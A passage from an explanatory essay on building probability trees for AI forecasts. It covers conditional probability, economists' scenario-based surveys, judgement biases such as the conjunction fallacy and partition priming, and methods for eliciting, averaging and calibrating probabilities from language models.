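P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A) = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

Now suppose that news about automated research persuades the forecaster to raise P(A) to 0.7, without changing either conditional probability.

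| End of the path | Calculation | If P(A) = 0.5 | If P(A) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research and a limit | P(A) × 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Automated research, no limit | P(A) × 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| No automated research, but a limit | P(not A) × 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Neither | P(not A) × 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| **Any path with a limit, P(B)** | first row + third row | **0.20** | **0.24** |

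Raising P(A) by 20 percentage points raises P(B) by only 4. The two conditional probabilities are 20 points apart, so each point added to P(A) adds a fifth of a point to P(B). For a reader who cares only about the limit, refining the conditional probabilities is more useful than refining P(A). P(A) matters a great deal if the concern is automated research without a limit, because the same change raises the probability of that combination from 0.35 to 0.49.

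The tree also exposes contradictions between a forecaster's answers. P(B) is a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.1, so it has to lie between them. If the same forecaster, asked separately, gives the limit a 35% chance, no value of P(A) makes the answers consistent, and at least one of them has to change.

A conditional probability is easy to confuse with its reverse. The chance of a limit given automated research is 0.3. Since P(A) is 0.5, the chance of both automated research and a limit is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The overall chance of a limit is 0.20, so the chance of automated research given a limit is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. A newspaper would therefore be right to report that if there is a limit, AI will probably be doing its own research, but wrong to report that if AI does its own research, there will probably be a limit.

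A conditional probability also doesn't measure cause and effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of LEAP's panel, conducted in May and June 2026, about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These figures don't show how much a government would reduce the danger by slowing AI down. The reduction could be less than the four-fifths they suggest, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as having fiercer rivalry between countries, and the rivalry might cause some of the extra danger whatever the speed of AI. A planner can still use the figures to judge how worried to be in each world.

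### What economists expect in each scenario

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used conditional forecasts to study how AI might affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using LEAP's scenarios, and then forecast the American economy in each scenario and overall.

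Economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving 45% to slow and 13% to rapid. Respondents again predicted which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, so some of the wording problems in LEAP's version also affect these figures.

The table shows the median economist's forecasts for 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
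|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

The law of total probability has a counterpart for averages, which provides a rough check on these answers. Weighting the three growth forecasts by the three scenario probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%, the same as the economists' overall forecast. For working hours, the calculation gives 12.6%, while the overall forecast is 10.1%. The rule applies to averages, but the table contains medians, which a few very high answers hardly affect, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the economists contradicted themselves. Karger and colleagues checked each respondent's forecasts for contradictions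 and invited respondents who had any to revise their answers.

The scenarios differ more by 2050. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% overall. The share of adults working or looking for work falls from about 62% to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, the equivalent of about 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households hold 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023. These changes would be big, but the United States has had similar growth and inequality before. Growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and wealth was last this concentrated in the late 1930s.

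Economists expected machines able to outperform people at most tasks to add only about a percentage point to growth. In their written explanations, they mostly cited delays. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Some economists also expected an ageing population and trade wars to offset part of the gain.

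The survey may have pushed respondents towards this answer by displaying historical data prominently beside the questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on those data too heavily. The sample may also have missed people with more dramatic views, since only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. The AI experts who took part expected 5.3% annual growth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, well above the economists' figure but far below the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed.

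### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

Two economists with different growth forecasts might disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI will do to the economy. The source of the disagreement shows which nodes of a tree need the most work. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from their mean).

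They did this by treating the panel as a lottery. First draw an economist at random, then draw a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and finally draw a growth rate from that economist's distribution for that scenario. Call the economist *I*, the scenario *R* and the growth rate *Y*. The researchers merged slow and moderate progress, so *R* is either "rapid" or "not rapid". With E for an average and Var for a variance, the total breaks into four parts:

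Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + Var(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*]).

Total variance is the sum of four parts: each economist's uncertainty about what happens within a scenario, disagreement between economists about what happens in that scenario, each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur, and disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are. The table lists them in the same order.

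| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Share of adults in the workforce in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the economy, given the scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the growth forecasts, disagreement about the economy is over fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress, the opposite of what Cunningham had argued.

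A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability below 7%, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. This spread has little effect on expected growth, because average growth is only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. Moving from 7% to 20% therefore changes expected growth by 0.13 × 1 ≈ 0.13 points. The middle half of the economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

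Merging the slow and moderate scenarios biases the result somewhat. Economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half of their answers running from 17% to 60%. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, they disagree about AI, but the calculation counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about the economy. A rough estimate from the published quartiles suggests that this misclassified disagreement makes up about a tenth of the 16.1%. Reclassifying it would make disagreement about AI several times larger than 0.3%, but still much smaller than disagreement about the economy.

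Karger and colleagues mention a similar weakness. Each scenario bundles coding, science, novels and robots, so two economists could imagine quite different AI systems under the label "rapid". The researchers think this had little effect, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. The researchers also had to infer each economist's forecast for the merged scenario from the other answers. On some questions, they excluded answers from more than a tenth of the economists, whose range for the rapid scenario was too wide to fit inside their overall range.

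The finding should hold despite these problems, at least for American economic statistics. It may not hold for outcomes such as human extinction, where AI capabilities could matter far more. For the economy, a tree that branches only on how good AI gets will leave nearly all the uncertainty within each branch. The tree needs at least one more node about how quickly companies adopt AI, or whether new jobs replace the old ones.

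### Detail that makes a future feel likely

A tree can't correct bad probabilities, and people regularly make certain mistakes when estimating them. The mistake most relevant to scenarios is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. This is always wrong, because every future containing both events also contains each of them.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In July 1982, psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second estimate was more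 than three times the first, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

The same psychologists also found the error when one person answered both questions. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. The forecasters may not have contradicted themselves in this way, because each group answered only one question. People in the first group may never have thought of Poland, a real danger that the second group's question mentioned, and so given too low an answer.

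The invasion of Poland made a suspension of relations easier to imagine because it supplied a cause. Scenario writers supply causes on purpose. In *AI 2027*, each event leads to the next, which makes the ending feel more likely than it is. But by the chain rule, each added event multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so a dated history with fifty details is less likely than its ending alone unless all those details are certain.

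Small changes to the questions prevented many of the mistakes. When the psychologists first asked a new group what percentage of the men were over 55, the share of students making the error fell from 65% to 31%. When they asked another group about numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, the share was 25%. These results support asking for the probability of each node before asking about a whole path, and perhaps asking in how many of 100 possible futures an event happens. Neither change guarantees correct answers, since at least a quarter of the students in each group still made the error.

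### Missing branches and different groupings

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to list what could go wrong with a system. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel supply and the ignition, plus one for all other problems. If someone removes the battery branch, its probability should move to "all other problems", because changing the diagram doesn't change how often batteries fail.

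Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault trees* that people were quite insensitive to what had been left out of a tree, and moved too little of the missing branches' probability to the catch-all branch. Russo and Kolzow tested three possible reasons in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. To separate these explanations, they varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. Failure to think of causes was a widespread problem, and uncertainty about sorting made it worse.

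This is a problem for the "anything else" branch of an AI forecast, which is meant to cover futures the forecaster hasn't thought of. People are poor at allowing for those. A forecaster who has written three careful scenarios and gives "anything else" 5% should ask what that 5% has to cover. For AI by 2036, it might include a war that destroys chip factories, a ban after a disaster, or a new kind of AI.

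Listing such possibilities will probably raise the estimate. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge an event's probability by how it is described, and that "unpacking" the description into its parts makes the event seem more likely. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two phrases mean the same thing. Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes it seem less likely.

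Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the mention of heart disease as a hint from the researcher that it matters. The final digit of each person's own phone number set the question: if it was 3, for example, that person estimated what share of couples had three children. A phone number can't be a hint about family size, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

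Unpacking therefore gives whoever writes the question some control over the answer. "What is the chance that AI progress stalls by 2036?" will tend to get a lower number than the same question followed by four ways it might stall. Neither wording is neutral. The longer question helps people who had forgotten some of the causes, but it can also lead them to add up several estimates that are each too high. Unpacking all the branches to a similar degree is safer than unpacking only the one that worries the questioner.

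The number of branches also affects the probabilities people assign. Fox and Clemen showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that these probabilities are biased towards an equal split among whatever branches people are given. They suggest that a typical person starts with equal probabilities and then adjusts too little.

Wording alone can change the equal split people start from. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* compares two questions about the same event, Sunday being the hottest day of next week. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, and pulls the answer towards 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and pulls the answer towards 1/7.

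*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes judgements like these as a mixture of a person's real evidence and a prior belief in equal chances. A simple version is

stated probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × *p*,

where *n* is the number of branches, *p* is what the person's evidence supports, and *w* is the strength of the pull towards an equal split. Suppose *w* is 0.3 and the evidence supports a 10% chance of rapid AI progress. With two branches, rapid and not rapid, the person says 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. With five branches, the same person with the same evidence says 13%.

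Nobody has measured *w* for the economists who gave rapid progress 14%. They were choosing among three scenarios, so any pull would have been towards 33%. If *w* were 0.3, their 14% would correspond to evidence supporting only about 6%. But 0.3 is a guess, and correcting for it would replace the economists' judgement with an invented number. Researchers could test for this bias in future surveys by giving half the respondents three scenarios and the other half the same scenarios with one split in two. If the two parts together receive a higher probability than the undivided scenario, part of the original number came from the layout of the question.

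Under the mixture model, a forecaster can partly correct the bias in answers about dates by asking for the probability that an event happens by the end of 2030 and, as a separate yes-or-no question, by the end of 2036. Both answers contain the same pull towards 50%, so subtracting the first from the second cancels it. The difference is the probability for 2031 to 2036 multiplied by 1 − *w*, so it is still too small. Asking directly about three periods doesn't allow this cancellation, because each answer is pulled towards 33%.

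### Multiplying too many steps

Forecasters who know about the conjunction fallacy can overcorrect. They break a future into many steps, give each a modest probability, multiply them all together and conclude that the future is next to impossible. This is valid only if each number after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. In general,

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

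The mistake is to use P(A₂) instead of P(A₂ | A₁), which treats the steps as independent. In the invented tree above, P(A) is 0.5 and P(B) is 0.20, so multiplying them gives 0.10 for automated research together with a limit. The correct figure is 0.15, because automated research makes the limit more likely. The same mistake doubles the probability of a limit without automated research, from 0.05 to 0.10.

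The error grows quickly with more steps. Suppose a scenario requires ten advances in AI, each with an 80% chance when considered alone. If they were independent, the chance of all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But advances in AI share causes, such as more computing power and better training methods, so if the first happens, the rest become more likely. If each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. A forecaster who assumes independence and one who accounts for shared causes could therefore agree about every advance considered separately, yet differ by a factor of more than four on the chance of the whole scenario.

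A low product can also be correct and still mislead, because it is the probability of only one route to an outcome. Automated AI research might arrive through ten particular advances, or through nine of them and a discovery that makes the tenth unnecessary. By the law of total probability, the probability of the outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes. Sceptics who multiply the probabilities of the steps in a detailed story may therefore show that the story is unlikely without showing that its outcome is unlikely.

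To handle these connections systematically, two of Herman Kahn's colleagues at RAND devised cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how the outcome of each factor would change the probabilities of the others. Millett describes a version from the Battelle Memorial Institute that used up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes by a target year. Experts gave every outcome a starting probability and filled in a table of how each would affect the others. A program then used the table to raise each outcome's probability to 1 or lower it to 0, and counted how often different combinations appeared.

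The method makes experts state dependencies that a written scenario leaves vague, but it requires many judgments from them. With 24 factors there are 276 pairs to consider, and even with only two outcomes per factor there are nearly 17 million possible combinations. Because the experts judge pairs, the table can miss the joint effect on a third development of two that matter only when both happen, such as cheap robots and a shortage of workers. A smaller tree can include that effect as a single conditional probability if its author thinks to ask for it.

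## Getting the probabilities out of a language model

A tree of three successive yes-or-no questions needs seven probabilities: one for the first question, two for the second (one for each answer to the first) and four for the third. Experts can take weeks to supply them, but a language model takes minutes and can redo them if someone adds a branch.

The answers depend a lot on how people ask, though, and forecasters have settled on much the same procedure. They fix the branches and resolution criteria, give the model up-to-date information, have it list base rates and arguments, and only then ask for a number. They repeat this several times, combine the answers, and correct the result for biases found on earlier questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system of that name, sets out a similar procedure of searching well, averaging independent runs, having a supervising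 model resolve disagreements between them, and then applying a statistical correction.

### Writing the question and briefing the model

One node in the invented tree above was a binding international limit, by the end of 2036, on training the most advanced AI models. A language model asked for the probability of this limit would have to choose its own definition of "binding", and might choose a different one each time. Putting the criteria in the question tells readers what the probability refers to, even if they dislike the definition. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) gives every question a source of truth, a resolution date and a format for the answer. Its question about who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, for example, depended on the official announcement from the Ukrainian parliament. For the AI limit, the criteria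 might require that on 31 December 2036 the United States and China both belong to a treaty in force that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single model.

Language models can draft such questions, but someone has to check them. Chandak and colleagues had one model write about 745,000 questions from news articles and another model screen them. The second model rejected 60%, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Those questions were about past events, whereas criteria for 2036 also have to cover unexpected developments, such as a treaty that limits something other than computing power.

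The next step is to state today's date in the prompt and describe what the best systems can do now, what companies are spending and which laws are in force. Without this, the model's information about AI stops at its knowledge cutoff, and a ten-year forecast would "predict" things that have already happened. The model may also report its cutoff incorrectly. When Chandak and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, for their cutoff, the answers were inconsistent, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The models usually treated questions about 2024 as questions about the future.

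Fresh information greatly improves forecasts on short-range questions. Chandak and colleagues found big improvements from supplying news articles, even though they excluded articles from the month before each question resolved. In a live test of the AIA system, the Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search. But whoever assembles the information can also steer the forecast. A briefing with ten articles about breakthroughs and none about delays will probably produce earlier dates.

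Then the forecaster asks the model for base rates and arguments. Both models and people can mistakenly give a rate for the wrong length of time. If a type of event happened in 3 of the last 30 years, its yearly rate is 10%, but the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This calculation assumes a constant rate and independent years, both of which are doubtful for AI. Seeing the rate and the adjustment written out is still better than receiving only the final number.

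### Three ways to read off a number

Suppose the node is whether AI will do most AI research unaided by the end of 2031. There are three common ways to get a probability:

- **Stated percentage:** ask the model for the chance, and it writes "35%".
- **Sampled frequency:** ask for a plain "yes" or "no" a hundred times and count the yeses.
- **Token probability:** ask for "yes" or "no" once and look up the probability the model gave to the token "yes" before choosing.

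Sampling a model's answers, reading its token probabilities and asking it to state a probability can give very different results even when nothing is wrong with the model. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best way to predict each toss is to say "heads" every time, so a well-trained model will do that too. The sampled frequency of "heads" is then 100% and its token probability is close to 1, although the chance of heads is 60%. To get 60%, one has to ask the model for the probability that the coin lands heads.

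A model that merely continues text has a different problem, because its token probabilities follow what people write. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, probably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Much of the writing about AI in the 2030s is fiction, advertising or warning, and writers probably under-report uneventful futures too. Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound method is to have the model state the probability, unless someone trains a separate probability estimator.

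Most experiments on calibration test a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions, and their results conflict on which measure of confidence is best. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason for the conflict. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Changing the text reversed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. However, stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones when Kim and Kang supplied the answers for the models to rate.

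*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three measures on 50 very hard science questions, using a small OpenAI model. Correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement between samples, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with token probability. Stated confidence did best at deciding which answers to keep and which to discard. With only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance, and the paper concludes that none of the measures is reliable enough to use alone. Combining them may help. For models that reason at length before answering, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that combining stated confidence with agreement between just two samples did much better than having the model judge its own reasoning in a separate pass.

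Token probabilities can also be useful in forecasting itself. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) used them to forecast events about 240 days ahead and achieved a Brier score of 0.186. That was 19% better than a widely available AI model's score, though the comparison is between a purpose-built estimator and a general-purpose system. Researchers also define token scores differently. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which mixes confidence about the event with confidence about the phrasing.

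Asking the model to state a percentage is the best of the three methods for the branches of a ten-year forecast. Companies often don't reveal the token probabilities of their strongest models. Counting how often the model answers "yes" fails on unlikely branches, because a model that gives a branch an 8% chance should answer "no" every time. It is still worth sampling the model repeatedly, asking for a percentage each time.

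### How the answer format changes the answer

The format of a question can change people's probabilities by orders of magnitude. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), a report on a long-range forecasting tournament, also includes a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" after reading ten examples of probabilities, from a coin flip to the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn American becomes president. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

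The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered. Either way, most of these respondents can't have had a definite probability in mind. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee reasonably expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

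*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested answer scales on language models but did not test odds. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered exam-style questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model. On a measure where 1 means that confidence reflects all the information available to the model about whether its answer is correct, the 0–20 scale raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 and that of Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89.

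The shorter scale is too coarse to adopt unchanged. Each step from 0 to 20 covers five percentage points, so a model can't give an answer between impossible and 5%, where several important AI branches belong. The finding about favourite numbers applies more directly, because when a model answers 15%, the forecaster can't assume that it has distinguished 15% from 13% or 18%. Dai and Wang also found that when they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' answers still clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

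It would be easy to repeat the extinction comparison on a model, asking for percentages in some sessions and odds in others, each with and without the examples. Anyone who wants to use a model's probability for a rare disaster should do this first. If the answers differ by a factor of a thousand, the model has no usable estimate.

Words are a poor substitute for numbers because the reader has to guess what probability a model means by "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) uses a test that forecasters could adopt. A model turns a number into a phrase and then, in a fresh query, turns the phrase back into a number. If the model uses probability words consistently, the second number should be close to the first.

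In another format, the model gives several estimates at once. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models give five estimates, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a model gives 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the weighted average is about 14%. This format records the high and low cases that a single number leaves out. But all five estimates come from one session, so they aren't independent.

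### One table or a session for each node

Once the tree is finished, the forecaster has to decide how much of it to show the model. If the model fills in the whole table in one session, the branches will normally add up to 100% and the definitions will probably stay the same throughout. But a language model generates each number from all the text before it, so early numbers influence later ones. If it has given 90% to the first three branches, it has only 10% left for "anything else", whatever probability it would have given that branch alone. A total of 100% isn't evidence of good judgement, because the model can reach it by subtraction.

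Asking about each node in its own session removes that influence and exposes contradictions, which the forecaster then has to reconcile. Suppose four branches come back as 25%, 40%, 30% and 20%, a total of 115%. Dividing each by 1.15 gives 22%, 35%, 26% and 17%, but this assumes that the model overstated every branch by the same proportion.

Separate sessions can also find different evidence. For example, the tree needs the probability of an international limit both if AI does most AI research by 2031 and if it doesn't. If only one session finds a hopeful article about treaty talks, some of the difference between the two answers will be due to luck. Giving both sessions the same file of evidence prevents this, but any bias in the file then affects the whole tree.

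Some evidence supports showing a model the alternatives together. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compared four ways of measuring a model's support for a statement. Offering the statement and its opposite as a pair of options did best on both benchmarks, ahead of separate true-or-false calls, repeated sampling and stated scores. The benchmarks test reasoning about compound answers, so the result may not carry over to forecasts.

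A reasonable compromise is to give each node its own session, spell out all its possible answers, and ask for the whole table separately as a check. The cost is modest. FutureSearch, one of the two commercial systems that Astral Codex Ten tried, used $8 of credit on a single forecast. At that price, running each of seven nodes five times would cost $280.

### What improves accuracy

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether careful prompt wording improves forecasts. Four models answered 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%, and 37 other prompts added something to it. A second experiment tested longer prompts and included two early reasoning models. The table shows some of the results. Negative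 numbers are improvements.

| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Give odds, then new odds if related statements were true | +0.023 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
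| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so even the best prompt made little difference. In the main analysis, only the prompts in the last three rows differed from the control by more than chance could easily explain, and all three made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found reliable gains from the question about 100 cases and from base rates. Combining the successful prompts gave no reliable improvement.

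The harm from "Bayesian" prompts is surprising because Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise a probability. It starts from a base rate and adjusts the odds according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Forecasts made with the Bayesian prompt were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. The models may have counted overlapping evidence more than once by treating it as independent, but Schoenegger and colleagues did not establish the cause.

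Later work supports this. Kevin Murphy of the University of British Columbia built a forecasting system that updates a probability and a summary of the evidence after each search. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), he reports that calculating the updates with Bayes' rule, using the model's own estimates of how strong the evidence was, gave less accurate forecasts than letting the model revise its probability informally. For scenario trees, this is a warning against having a model combine conditional probabilities itself. The model can supply the conditional probabilities, and a spreadsheet can multiply them.

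Asking for a story also seems to make a model's forecasts less accurate. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models forecast only about as well through a narrative as the previous generation did when asked directly. Scenario writers should therefore get the probabilities before they ask a model to write the scenarios.

The choice of model and the program around it, called the scaffold, matter more than the prompt. Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting programs since 2024. In the first four quarters, results depended most on whether a program used one of the strongest models available, and some very simple programs with such a model finished in the top five. By autumn 2025 nearly everyone used a strong model, and the scaffold began to matter. The five best programs beat the same sort of model without a scaffold by 5 to 11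 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The models themselves improve by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added about as much as roughly six months to a year of model improvement.

Good scaffolds search repeatedly, using what one search finds to plan the next, and draw on more than one news source, although no single search service was consistently best. In a Metaculus survey of 39 people who had built forecasting programs, the prizewinners typically made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, and 86% of the prizewinners combined several forecasts. These are correlations from a small survey, and careful people may have done all of these things at once. The popular technique of having a model play several different characters brought little or no benefit.

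Many winners also limited their forecasts to a range such as 2% to 98%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, under which one confident mistake can wipe out months of small gains, and the limits reduce the loss when a program misreads a question. A ten-year AI forecast shouldn't automatically use the same limits, because a 2% floor would make a 0.1% chance of disaster twenty times too high.

### Combining several runs

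A model's answer varies from run to run, so averaging several runs usually improves it. Murphy ran his system five times on each question and found that accuracy rose with the number of runs. On one question the five runs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, because different searches turned up different evidence.

There are two usual ways to average. Suppose five runs give 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The ordinary mean is 17%. The alternative is to convert each probability *p* into log-odds,

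logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

average those, and convert back, which gives 14%. Log-odds averaging gives more weight to answers close to 0% or 100%, and in Murphy's tests it did slightly better. For a full table of branches the ordinary mean has a practical advantage. If every run's table adds up to 100%, so does the average.

AIA Forecaster has a supervising model look into disagreements between forecasts instead of just averaging them. Murphy tried a version of this in preliminary tests and found it worse than a simple mean, so whether the extra step helps may depend on details of the system.

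Averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. If each run's error has variance *s*² and any two errors have correlation *r*, the error of the average of *n* runs has variance

*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Five runs cut the variance by 80% when *r* = 0 but by only 16% when *r* = 0.8. At *r* = 0.8, no number of runs can cut it by more than 20%. Runs of one model share training text and often search results, so *r* is likely to be high. Using models from different companies lowers *r* somewhat, which is why many successful programs mix them.

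### Correcting the result with Platt scaling

Averages of this kind are often too close to 50%. Each run may have found only part of the evidence, and the average doesn't reflect how strong the evidence would look all together. Platt scaling is the standard correction. It turns a forecast *p* into a new forecast *p*′ by

logit(*p*′) = *a* × logit(*p*) + *b*.

Forecasters choose the *a* and *b* that score best on questions that have already resolved. If *a* is above 1, the formula moves forecasts away from 50%, and if *a* is below 1, it moves them toward 50%. A positive *b* raises every forecast, and a negative *b* lowers every forecast.

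With *b* = 0 and *a* = √3 ≈ 1.73, the value *AIA Forecaster* uses, an averaged forecast of 20% becomes about 8.3%. The original odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.73 raises the odds to that power, giving 0.25^1.73 ≈ 0.091. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.091/1.091 ≈ 0.083.

Correcting the forecast from 20% to 8.3% is a big change, and it helps only if the true chance is closer to 8.3% than to 20%. If the true chance is 8.3%, the correction improves the expected Brier score by (0.200 − 0.083)² ≈ 0.014, and if it is 20%, the correction worsens the score by the same amount. Metaculus measured an average improvement of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, both well beyond what chance would explain. Murphy found no clear overall improvement for his system with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an earlier trial with a different model showed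 small gains.

The right value of *a* also varies. AIA Forecaster's developers took √3 from theoretical work on combining forecasts. A value of 2.27 fitted their test questions best and would turn the 20% into 4%, but they didn't use it because they worried about overfitting to one benchmark. Other models need the opposite correction. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that one Qwen model gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened only half the time, so its forecasts should move towards 50%.

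There are no resolved ten-year forecasts about AI from which to choose *a* and *b*, and values that suit questions about next month may not suit questions about 2036. In a tree, the result also depends on whether the correction is applied before or after multiplying. In the earlier example, automated AI research had a probability of 0.5, and a limit on training had a probability of 0.3 if that happened, so the path with both had a probability of 15%. With *a* = √3, correcting the two nodes before multiplying gives 9.4%, while correcting the product gives 4.7%. The method has no rule for choosing between them. It is better to publish the uncorrected probabilities and show separately how much a correction would change them.

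### Three forecasts about the common cold

The forecast about colds in 2040 mentioned earlier illustrates most of this procedure on a long-range question. The two commercial systems estimated a 7% and an 8.8% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by then, and the human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. FutureSearch's system, which gave the 7% estimate, had three subordinate programs searching within two minutes, finished in five minutes and cited 212 sources.

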